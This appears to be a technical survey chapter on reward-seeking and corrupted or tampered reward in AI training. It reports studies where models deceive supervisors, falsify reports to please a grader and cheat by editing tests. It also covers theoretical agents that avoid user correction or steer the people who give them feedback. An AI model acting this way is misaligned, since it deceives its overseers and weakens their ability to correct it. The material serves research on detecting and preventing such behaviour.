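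The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI system acting on it, so the model couldn't imitate an example. The researchers kept the claims out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and give the answer the testers seemed to want.

They included the developers' preference for a different reason. If a model learns only that the grader likes a certain style, it may infer that users like it too and adopt it to help them, as happened in preliminary tests. If the documents also say that the developers want the opposite, a model that adopts the style is much less likely to be doing so to help users.

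*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's shorter account of the study, defines the *grader gap* for a behaviour f as

$$\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The first term is how often the model does f when it has learned that the grader wants f and the developers don't. The second is how often it does f when it has learned the reverse. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader more than with the developers.

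The main tests used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew on average from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was the developers, users or an invented EU law. Gaps between pairs of parties that didn't include the grader changed much less. The increase in the grader gap was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

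The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, developers want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, developers want the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

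A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, produced similar results. In some cases, the model's written reasoning included both the developers' demand for honesty and the likely grade before it chose to deceive the supervisor.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure by training three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome a tendency already present in the original model.

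They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. After this training, the average grader gap for a choice of coding style rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention cheating, so the models had apparently learned something more general than a particular trick.

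These results are good evidence that beliefs about the grader can cause a model to act against what it has learned its developers want. An ideal value learner that knew its developers wanted honesty would have no reason to lie after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, so it would not behave like the late checkpoint.

The evidence is weaker for any individual choice, because the models didn't always recall both halves of the documents. In one published example, a model remembered that the grader wanted single quotation marks but not that the developers wanted double ones, so it could have treated the grader's preference as the best available evidence of what was wanted. The honesty example in which the model recalled both preferences is harder to explain this way.

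The study doesn't show that a model values reward for its own sake. A model might seek approval to avoid changes to some other goal, and it would show the same grader gap. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward in the current episode, and argues that several related motives are at least about as plausible. These motives could lead to different behaviour once nobody is grading the model.

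It is also unclear how common this tendency is. The upward trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the checkpoints had not received safety training, which might have changed their behaviour. Training on invented documents may have had side effects. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which might recognise that the beliefs were planted.

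## When the reported reward is wrong

The convergence theorem for monitored problems assumed a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. Real sensors, programs and people also report rewards that are false. Everitt and colleagues model this with a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, which adds a *corruption function* C to the standard model. If Ṙ(s) is the true reward of state s, the learner sees the observed reward

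$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)).$$

In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward of 1. The function C, which maps true reward to observed reward, turns every reward into 1 in the shower but leaves rewards unchanged in the kitchen, where the sensor works. Regret counts only true reward, so a robot that stays in the shower has high regret even though its sensor shows the maximum.

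This kind of error, unlike noise, is the same on every visit. The robot could enter the shower a thousand times and see a reward of 1 each time. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a milder problem, in which an adversary has a fixed chance, below 1/2, of being able to replace each observed reward. Most observations of any state are then still genuine, so repeated visits help identify the true reward.

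Suppose each endpoint on the fork has a 10% chance of a sensor that someone has wired backwards, so that it always shows 0 for 1 and 1 for 0. The learner's best plan is still to try L and move to R if L shows 0. If L shows 1, it is worth 0.9 on average, so the expected total is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 9 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 9 \times 0.5 = 6.8,$$

compared with 7.25 for perfect sensors. In a very long run, the learner averages 0.70 per episode. If the same 10% errors occurred afresh on each visit, it could average them out and approach 0.75.

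### The no-free-lunch theorem

The learner on the fork can still use its sensors because it knows they are usually right. Everitt and colleagues prove that without such knowledge, every learner can fail badly. If every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof takes any world and builds its opposite. In the opposite world, each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function changes to compensate:

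$$C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x).$$

The two changes cancel, so the learner sees the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t.

Let the best policy in the first world earn M, the worst earn m, and the learner earn G. The learner's regret there is M − G. In the opposite world, the best policy earns t − m and the learner earns t − G, so the learner's regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more.

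Suppose that on the fork, L always shows 1 and R always shows 0. Either both sensors are right or both are backwards. A learner that always goes to L earns 10 if they are right and 0 if they are backwards, while one that alternates earns 5 either way. No policy can guarantee more than 5. Similarly, the robot can't rule out that its reward for baking cakes is false and its reward for showering is genuine.

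Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the theorem allows observed rewards to have no connection with true ones. Designers therefore have to assume some connection, and their guarantee depends on which one they choose.

### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

Observed rewards can be far from the true ones, as in the shower example and in a boat-racing game where an agent scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. Everitt and colleagues therefore allow errors of any size but limit where they occur. Certain *safe* states always show the true reward, and at most q of the remaining *risky* states are corrupt. They also assume that the learner can reach every state and stay in any of them, and that high rewards are common.

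Even then, a learner can do almost as badly as possible. This applies to the ordinary agent, which has observed reward as its goal, and also to the agent that uses reward only as evidence. For both, there are problems in which average regret per step approaches

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

where n is the number of risky states.

Suppose there are ten risky states, at most two of them corrupt, and the learner has visited them all and seen rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It settles in the state that showed 1. In one possible world, that state is really worth 0.1, and the state that showed 0.1 is really worth 1. This world has only two corrupt states and is consistent with everything the learner has seen. In it, the learner loses 0.9 at every step and never finds out. With 100 risky states, the loss is 0.99 per step. The learner might instead settle in the state that showed 0.9, but in another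 possible world that state's reward is the inflated one.

This is a worst case. A learner will usually do well if such swaps are rare and its prior reflects that. But a learner that searches widely for high observed rewards is likely to find states where the sensor reports too high a reward, so it may well rank these corrupt states above the others.

The trap works because the learner has a predictable favourite. *Quantilisation* avoids this by choosing at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. With the right threshold, average regret is at most

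$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

where |S| is the number of states. With two corrupt states out of 100, this is about 0.26. In a small grid with one corrupt tile and four good ones worth 0.9 each, Q-learning earned an average true reward of 0.009, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the best of them earned 0.38, so the method depends on good states outnumbering corrupt ones.

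*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on a framework that instead assumes observed and true rewards are correlated when the agent follows a trusted reference policy. The weaker the correlation, the closer the agent should stay to that policy. Like quantilisation, this limits the harm from false rewards without identifying which rewards are false.

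### Getting reports from other states

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent receives reports of a state's reward only from that state. The robot's only information about the shower comes from the sensor that the shower has short-circuited, so the robot has no other report to check it against.

Full observation has the same weakness, because the learner records each visited state's reward while in that state. A current-state query has it too, and the learner also loses c for the false answer. An any-state query can avoid it, because the robot can ask someone in the kitchen about the shower.

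Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled feedback*. Every report that reaches the learner in state s has the form

$$\langle s',\ \hat{R}_s(s')\rangle$$

Here R̂_s(s′) is the reward that the learner sees, while in s, for a randomly chosen state s′. The report is blank if s gives no information about s′. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case where every report is blank unless s′ = s. With an any-state query, the learner chooses s′ instead. A corrupt state is now one where the learner may receive false reports, whether about that state or another.

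The smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, at most one of them corrupt. With decoupled feedback, suppose the learner hears in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. With self-reports, it hears in the first state only that the first is worth 0, and in the second only that the second is worth 1. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt for each possibility to be true:

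| True rewards of the two states | Decoupled reports: (0, 1) and (0, 1) | Self-reports: 0 from the first, 1 from the second |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Neither | Neither |
| (0, 0) | Both | The second |
| (1, 1) | Both | The first |
| (1, 0) | Both | Both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, decoupled reports leave only (0, 1), while self-reports leave three possibilities.

In all three of these, the second state is at least as good as the first, so a learner choosing between the two doesn't need to know which is true. The ambiguity matters once there is another option, such as the endpoint M worth 0.6. The learner should then go to the second state if it is worth 1 and to M otherwise, but it can't tell from self-reports whether the second state is worth 1.

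### How many reports are enough

Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can find the true reward function if every state meets at least one of two conditions:

- The learner can observe its reward from a safe state.
- The learner can observe its reward from more than 2q states, where at most q states are corrupt.

Under the first condition, the learner uses the report from the safe state. Under the second, it takes a majority vote. If two states may be corrupt, five reports are enough because at least three must be right. Four are not enough because they could split two against two.

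The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state example, q is 1 and each state has only two observers, one fewer than the theorem requires. The learner succeeded because the two reports on each state happened to agree. If they had disagreed, the learner would have had no way to choose between them.

When these conditions hold, the average regret of the agent that uses reward as evidence shrinks to zero. Decoupled feedback therefore gives this agent a way to discover that some of its evidence is false, which it lacked before. The proof guarantees only that learning takes finite time. It uses a learner that moves at random, and for a grid with 25 states, four actions and at most five steps between any two states, the proof's bound on learning time is about 330 billion steps.

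### Demonstrations, stories and careful evaluations

Everitt and colleagues apply these conditions to three other ways of learning what people value.

A demonstration gives evidence about the states a person could reach from the current one. If the person turns left, what lies to the left is probably better. Only a few nearby states provide such evidence about any given state, so there may be too few for a majority vote. In one example, the robot misreads whatever the person does in state 2 as a wish to stay there. The person may prefer state 2, or may prefer state 1 and be misread. The person's actions have no effect in state 1, so they provide no evidence there. A robot that considers misreading unlikely stays in state 2 and may have the maximum possible regret. This example is more contrived than the shower example, so Everitt and colleagues think that learners using demonstrations may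 be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

Stories can describe almost any situation, and the learner can hear them in many places, so they can plausibly meet the majority condition. Careful evaluations can meet the other condition. For example, if the designers have made sure that the laboratory's sensors work, the robot can return there and ask about the shower.

Combining sources makes the conditions easier to meet. People, for example, learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements. *MAVRL* (2026) offers some experimental support. It trains reward models on several types of feedback at once, and when one type was misleading, the others made up for it in most cases.

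### When the error follows the question

All of this assumes that errors depend on where the learner receives a report, not on which state the report is about. That is reasonable for a broken sensor. But people who judge the shower from the same misleading description will give the same wrong answer in the laboratory and in the kitchen, so every place where the learner receives that answer counts as corrupt.

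Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply decoupling to actions instead of states. At each step, their agent draws one action to take and, independently, another to ask about. A supervisor rates the second action by its long-term consequences. They similarly assume that the action the agent takes may distort the rating, but by an amount that doesn't depend on which action is rated.

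Suppose working deserves a rating of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing it adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. An agent that gets ratings for its own actions sees 1 for working and 10 for the button. Suppose the agent instead chooses which action to ask about separately from which action it takes, and presses the button half the time. The extra 10 then affects half the questions about each action, so the average ratings are 6 for working and 5 for the button, and the difference between them is still correct.

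They tested this in a simulated 3D world, where agents collected apples and could disturb the blocks that stored their feedback:

| Agent | Episodes with distorted feedback | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ratings of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Ratings of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't disturb | 6% | 14.8 |

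Most of the improvement came from using ratings. Ratings already include long-term consequences, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead for chances to distort its feedback. Decoupling brought the rate down to that of an agent with nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people would rate actions they hadn't seen.

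Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. An action might raise the rating only for questions about that same action. If the button adds 10 only when the agent asks about the button, and the agent presses it on half of its steps, pressing gets an average rating of 5 while working still gets 1. The agent then learns to press the button. But if it presses the button on only 5% of steps, the average is 0.5 and working gets the higher rating. They therefore suggest that decoupling may still work as long as, at every step, the agent is unlikely enough to choose such an action.

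### When observers make the same mistakes

The majority condition doesn't require independent errors, but it does require a small q. If the errors have a common cause, many observers may be wrong at once.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether nine language models from seven families make independent errors. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for example whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

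Kohli summarises the overlap with a standard formula for the number of effectively independent votes among k judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here it was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. However many similar judges joined the panel, the number would stay below about 2.6. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. One evaluation from a reliable source can therefore be more useful than many reports from similar ones, which favours the safe-state condition over the majority vote.

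### A person who is wrong everywhere in the same way

Decoupled feedback gives no protection in the extreme case where every report comes from people who share the same mistake. No report contradicts another, so the learner can't distinguish consistently wrong reports from correct ones.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a related result for behaviour. Suppose someone always walks to L. They may value L and choose well, or value R and always choose what they value least. Both descriptions fit every observation, in this environment and any other. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the values and the way of choosing makes a description only slightly longer. One of the simplest explanations is that the person has no preferences and follows a fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann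 conclude that the learner needs assumptions about how people reason, and that it can't get these from observation alone.

Few designers would worry that people always choose what they value least. More ordinary biases are harder to dismiss, and Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show that these can be just as hard to detect. They model a user who learns from experience which options tend to succeed, but who perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

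$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

If u = 1 and v = 0.5, an option that works 20% of the time seems to the user to work 60% of the time. The user makes the same choices as an unbiased user whose option really works 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell which user it is watching.

Intervening can help detect some biases. Suppose the observer makes a user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, but a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it because they are already confident in it and dismiss most failures. The test doesn't work for every bias. If v = 0, for example, the user overlooks some successes but notices every failure, so they respond to a run of failures as an unbiased user would. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

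### Faulty checkers in language-model training

An automatic checker that scores a language model's answers can also wrongly accept a certain kind of answer every time the model produces one. Ordinary training includes no second report of the reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of such errors and conclude that whether the model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

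Random errors are usually the milder problem. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that they slow learning in proportion to

$$J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

where the δs are the probabilities of rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one. If both are 20%, correct answers still get a reward 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%, so J is 0.6 and the model learns more slowly. If both are 50%, J is zero and it learns nothing. Beyond that, wrong answers earn more than correct ones, as with the backwards sensors on the fork.

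Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that depend on the answer. They trained small language models on sums of decimal numbers, using a perfect checker to which they added one kind of error at a time:

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
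| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses |

With a perfect checker, a model reached about 86% accuracy. With the "Certainly" error it reached 64%, and with the "python" error it ended below 1%. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it in front of mostly sound reasoning, but those that learned to write "python" produced code and made up its output, so training reinforced a bad way of doing sums.

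The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results. It seems to have pushed the models steadily towards answers that were too high or too low.

This distinction also explains why recent studies seem to disagree. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mainly tested randomly flipped rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used wrong reference answers written by models, and notes that real labelling errors are often systematic. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

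Occasional access to a trusted checker works somewhat like a safe state. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on one in ten training steps, the errors that would otherwise have stopped improvement too early mostly only slowed it. Preventing the collapse required using the perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept writing the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct work. The learner in Everitt and colleagues' theorem would have relied on the trusted checker and ignored the other, but this training method learns from both in the same way.

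A false reward of this kind also affected ChatGPT. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward signal and filtered its training data, but that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

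## When the learner can influence the answers

A restaurant owner has two reasons to be wary of comment cards. Some guests falsely praise a meal they disliked. A waiter might also hand out the cards just after bringing a free dessert, in which case the guests' answers can be sincere but still depend on what the waiter did.

A report is influenced if it would have been different had the learner acted differently, even though what it describes would have been the same. On the fork, a backwards sensor gives reports that are false but not influenced, because nothing the learner does changes the wiring. The robot in the shower has both problems, because its sensor gives a wrong reading and the robot gets that reading only by choosing to stand there.

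### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. They write P(R | h, ρ) for the probability that a learning process ρ assigns to reward function R after a complete history h. Armstrong (2017), in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, had already proposed a definition of this kind, on the grounds that question-and-answer sessions, observation of people and other methods all end with such probabilities. A policy π is then worth

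$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h).$$

The agent's score comes from whichever reward function it ends up with, so it can raise that score either by doing well or by ending up with a reward function that is easy to do well on.

The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so success is worth 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor one. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother. Neither parent lies, but the child learns nothing new and has chosen its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

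Now suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whatever the goal. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. But a banker would have done better by asking the father (10 instead of 9), and so would a doctor (1 instead of 0).

### Riggable and influenceable processes

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. It is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history, the average reward function the agent will end up with,

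$$\sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h', \rho)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy π. Here h′ runs over the complete histories that could follow h. If some policy can shift this average, the process is *riggable*.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment μ alone determines the probabilities of the reward functions, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

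$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Otherwise it is *influenceable*. Both properties depend on the agent's prior as well as on its rule for learning. The child always follows the same rule, but the result varies with what it believes about its parents:

| What the child believes | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |
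| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | No | Yes |
| Both will give the same answer, equally likely to be either | No | No |

In the middle case, the chance of hearing "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't shift the average. But suppose that in one world the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the environment alone determined which career is right, the mother's answer could make the child certain only if banking were right in that world, and the father's only if medicine were. Both can't be true, so the child's choice of parent must affect which career is right.

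An agent can exploit a process that is unriggable but influenceable. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will be rewarded if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps. But the agent will swap, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

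### How the two properties are related

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. The agent updates its beliefs about the environment by Bayes' rule, so whatever it does, its updated beliefs, averaged over the possible observations, equal its current beliefs. Since the reward function depends only on the environment, the agent can't change the expected reward function either.

The converse holds only in a weaker form. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history, if they may enlarge the set of possible environments. Both processes then recommend the same policies. For the child in the middle row, the construction uses these goals:

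| What the parents would say | Goal in the equivalent process |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |
| One of each | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |

If the mother says "banker", the first and third rows are equally likely, and their average is the banker reward function. The equivalence is therefore correct, but it is not very reassuring, because no parent asked for a goal that penalizes medicine, and the chess player would still choose to lose since the recommended policies are the same.

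Two further results concern choices like the child's in the version with the penalty. A policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the agent might learn. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. Suppose some alternative were guaranteed to do better than the best policy. For each reward function, they pick a threshold between the alternative's worst result and the best policy's best result. Averaging these thresholds gives a threshold for any mixture of reward functions. The alternative's value is then above the threshold for its average learned reward function, and the best policy's value is below the threshold for its own. In an unriggable process, the average learned reward function is the same for both policies, so the alternative has the higher value, which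 contradicts the assumption that the other policy was best.

For a riggable process, they show that such a sacrifice is always possible after a change in what the candidate reward functions reward. At some point in the history, two actions must lead to different reward functions on average. They keep the learning rule and assign these rewards:

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function that a leads to | 1 | 2 |
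| Reward function that b leads to | −1 | 0 |

The agent compares 1 for action a with 0 for action b, so it takes a, even though b is better by 1 under both reward functions. The theorem implies only that the learning rule of an agent with a riggable process doesn't prevent behavior this bad. The agent's actual rewards may not lead to it.

### Asking what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues propose a fix that works for any learning process, which they illustrate with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't affect its goal. If its goal is whatever reward the envelope contains in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. The corrected instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, so any note the agent writes no longer determines its goal.

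In general, the designers pick a default policy d, and the agent's goal is the reward function it would have learned by following d:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid d, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

They tested this in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step had a reward of −0.1. Before asking either parent, the agent gave each career a probability of 1/2. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer defined the correct goal.

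| What the parents will say | Ordinary agent, by its own standard | Ordinary agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will answer, but it walks to her anyway because its goal is set only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money. Asking the father would cut its expected score from 4.9 to 0.7. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer, and often pursues the wrong career as a result. On the fork, by contrast, a free and honest answer can never lower the learner's expected total.

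The repair has drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the default policy, and a poor choice gives a poor goal. The agent must also predict what would have happened under that policy, which can take a lot of computation. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the agent may ignore a real correction from its user if the user wouldn't have made that correction under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want the guarantee must therefore decide much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

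### Selecting evidence and steering it

Under full observation, the learner chooses its evidence by choosing which states to visit. On the fork this is harmless. A visit to L moves the probability that L is good from 1/2 to either 1 or 0, with equal chances, so the average stays at 1/2. A visit to R leaves that probability at 1/2. The learner can choose which endpoint to learn about, but it can't affect the values because they were drawn before the first episode.

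A learner that makes queries also chooses what to ask, when, and often whom, which gives it more ways to go wrong. Suppose it can ask either an expert who is always right about L or a flatterer who calls L good whatever its value. A Bayesian learner that knows this learns nothing from the flatterer and expects 5 − c after asking him, compared with 7.5 − c after asking the expert. A learner that, like the child, treats any answer as final values asking the flatterer at 10 − c. It therefore asks the flatterer, goes to L every time, and actually gets 5 − c on average.

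The same thing can happen with an honest person if the learner chooses when to stop. Suppose the answers about L are independent and each is right 80% of the time. The learner asks once, and asks again only if the first answer is "bad". A learner that treats the last answer as final has a 66% chance of concluding that L is good, up from 50% with a single question. A Bayesian learner that counts both answers ends with a probability of 0.8, 0.5 or about 0.06 that L is good, and these still average 1/2 when weighted by how often each occurs.

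Choosing informative questions therefore favours no particular conclusion when something outside the learner's control settles the true reward and the learner correctly allows for how its choices affect the answers. It becomes steering when the answer itself defines the goal, or when the learner's model of the person leaves out the learner's influence.

The second condition is hard to meet with people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that researchers could bring people's choices close to either of two target preference models by training the people or by changing what they saw when they compared two pieces of behaviour. The researchers wanted the answers to fit the learning algorithm's assumptions, which could make them easier to interpret. But a learner that controlled the interface could use the same methods to get answers that served its objective.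 However, when people had to apply their training to a new kind of task, they did not conform to one of the two models, perhaps because they were tired.

The first condition can fail too. Uesato and colleagues describe a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is, and gradually makes the user easier to satisfy. Each answer may accurately report what the user now wants, but the assistant has changed the preferences it was supposed to learn about.

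### Which path each design removes

*Causal influence diagrams* make these differences easier to see. A square stands for an agent's decision, a diamond for something it tries to maximize, and a circle for anything else. Arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use two rules to read causal diagrams. An agent can have a reason to control something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. If every path from there to the reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. A diagram can therefore rule out a reason to tamper, but it can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only a possible effect.

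They apply this to a grid where the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. Its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. Passing the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also change the reward function by standing on certain tiles.

| Design | Path that runs through the reward function or the user's feedback | What the best agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Action → reward function → reward | Makes both objects rewarding and collects both |
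| Scores future states with its present reward function, and plans for later changes | Action → later reward function → later action → state → reward | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| The same, but plans as if the reward function will never change | None | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Infers the true reward function directly | Action → feedback → later action → state → reward | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
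| Uses the reward function a safe default policy would have led to | Only through information about that reward function | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The second design removes the direct path from the reward function to the reward but leaves an indirect one. The agent has an incentive to make its future self keep its present goal, so it avoids correction. The third design also removes this path, but its agent doesn't prepare for corrections it could have predicted.

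Direct inference corresponds to the value learner, which treats feedback as evidence about the true reward. Because of the remaining path, the learner has a reason to seek better information, though Everitt and colleagues warn that it might do so by forcefully interrogating the user. The learner also needs assumptions about how feedback relates to the true reward, and it can't get these from its data. A common assumption is that people choose approximately rationally, but this doesn't describe feedback the learner has already tampered with.

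*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the same contrast between two well-known proposals. In reward modelling, the agent's actions affect the feedback that trains the reward model, and the model supplies the reward, so the actions can influence the reward through the feedback. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and an agent share a reward function that only the person knows. The person's preferences determine the reward directly, and the agent learns about them by watching the person act, though it may never find out exactly how much reward it earned.

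The diagrams also cover systems that only answer questions. A system that earns reward for accurate predictions about a company's shares could predict that they will be worthless, and investors who trust it might then make the prediction come true. A *counterfactual oracle* earns reward for accurately predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, which removes the path from the prediction to the share price.

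These conclusions depend on the arrows the designers leave out. For example, Everitt and colleagues assume that nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function. If other people could inspect it, the agent might change the function to convince them that it was willing to cooperate.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

In decoupled approval, a method from Uesato and colleagues, the agent asks for a rating of an action k, drawn separately from the action it takes but from the same policy π. The rating changes only the probability of k. This removes a path within a single step by which the action taken could distort the rating and so change the agent's tendency to repeat that action. A supervisor could also remove this path by rating every proposed action before the agent takes it, but the agent would have to wait each time.

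Their proof for policy-gradient methods takes one line. Let δ be the true rating of k and C the distortion, which depends on the state the agent has moved to but not on k. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta + C)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\right] + \mathbb{E}[C]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(k)\right]$$

where ∇ log π(k) is the change to the policy that makes k more likely. The distortion separates from the rest because the agent draws the two actions independently. The last factor is zero, since the probabilities of all the actions must add to 1 and raising some means lowering others. On average, the agent therefore learns exactly as it would from undistorted ratings. The assumption about C is stronger than the one in the theorem on decoupled feedback, which allowed errors of any form but limited how many states could produce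 them.

Choosing the action and the question independently at each step isn't enough for Q-learning, because the policy changes during training. In the example of the button that adds 10 to every rating, the agent both presses the button more and asks about it more in periods when the policy favours it, so questions about the button tend to get inflated answers. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving a larger update to actions the agent seldom asks about. With this correction, the agent strongly favoured working over pressing the button in 98 of 100 runs with random starting values. It did so in 15 runs without the correction, and in none when the ratings were for the action it had taken.

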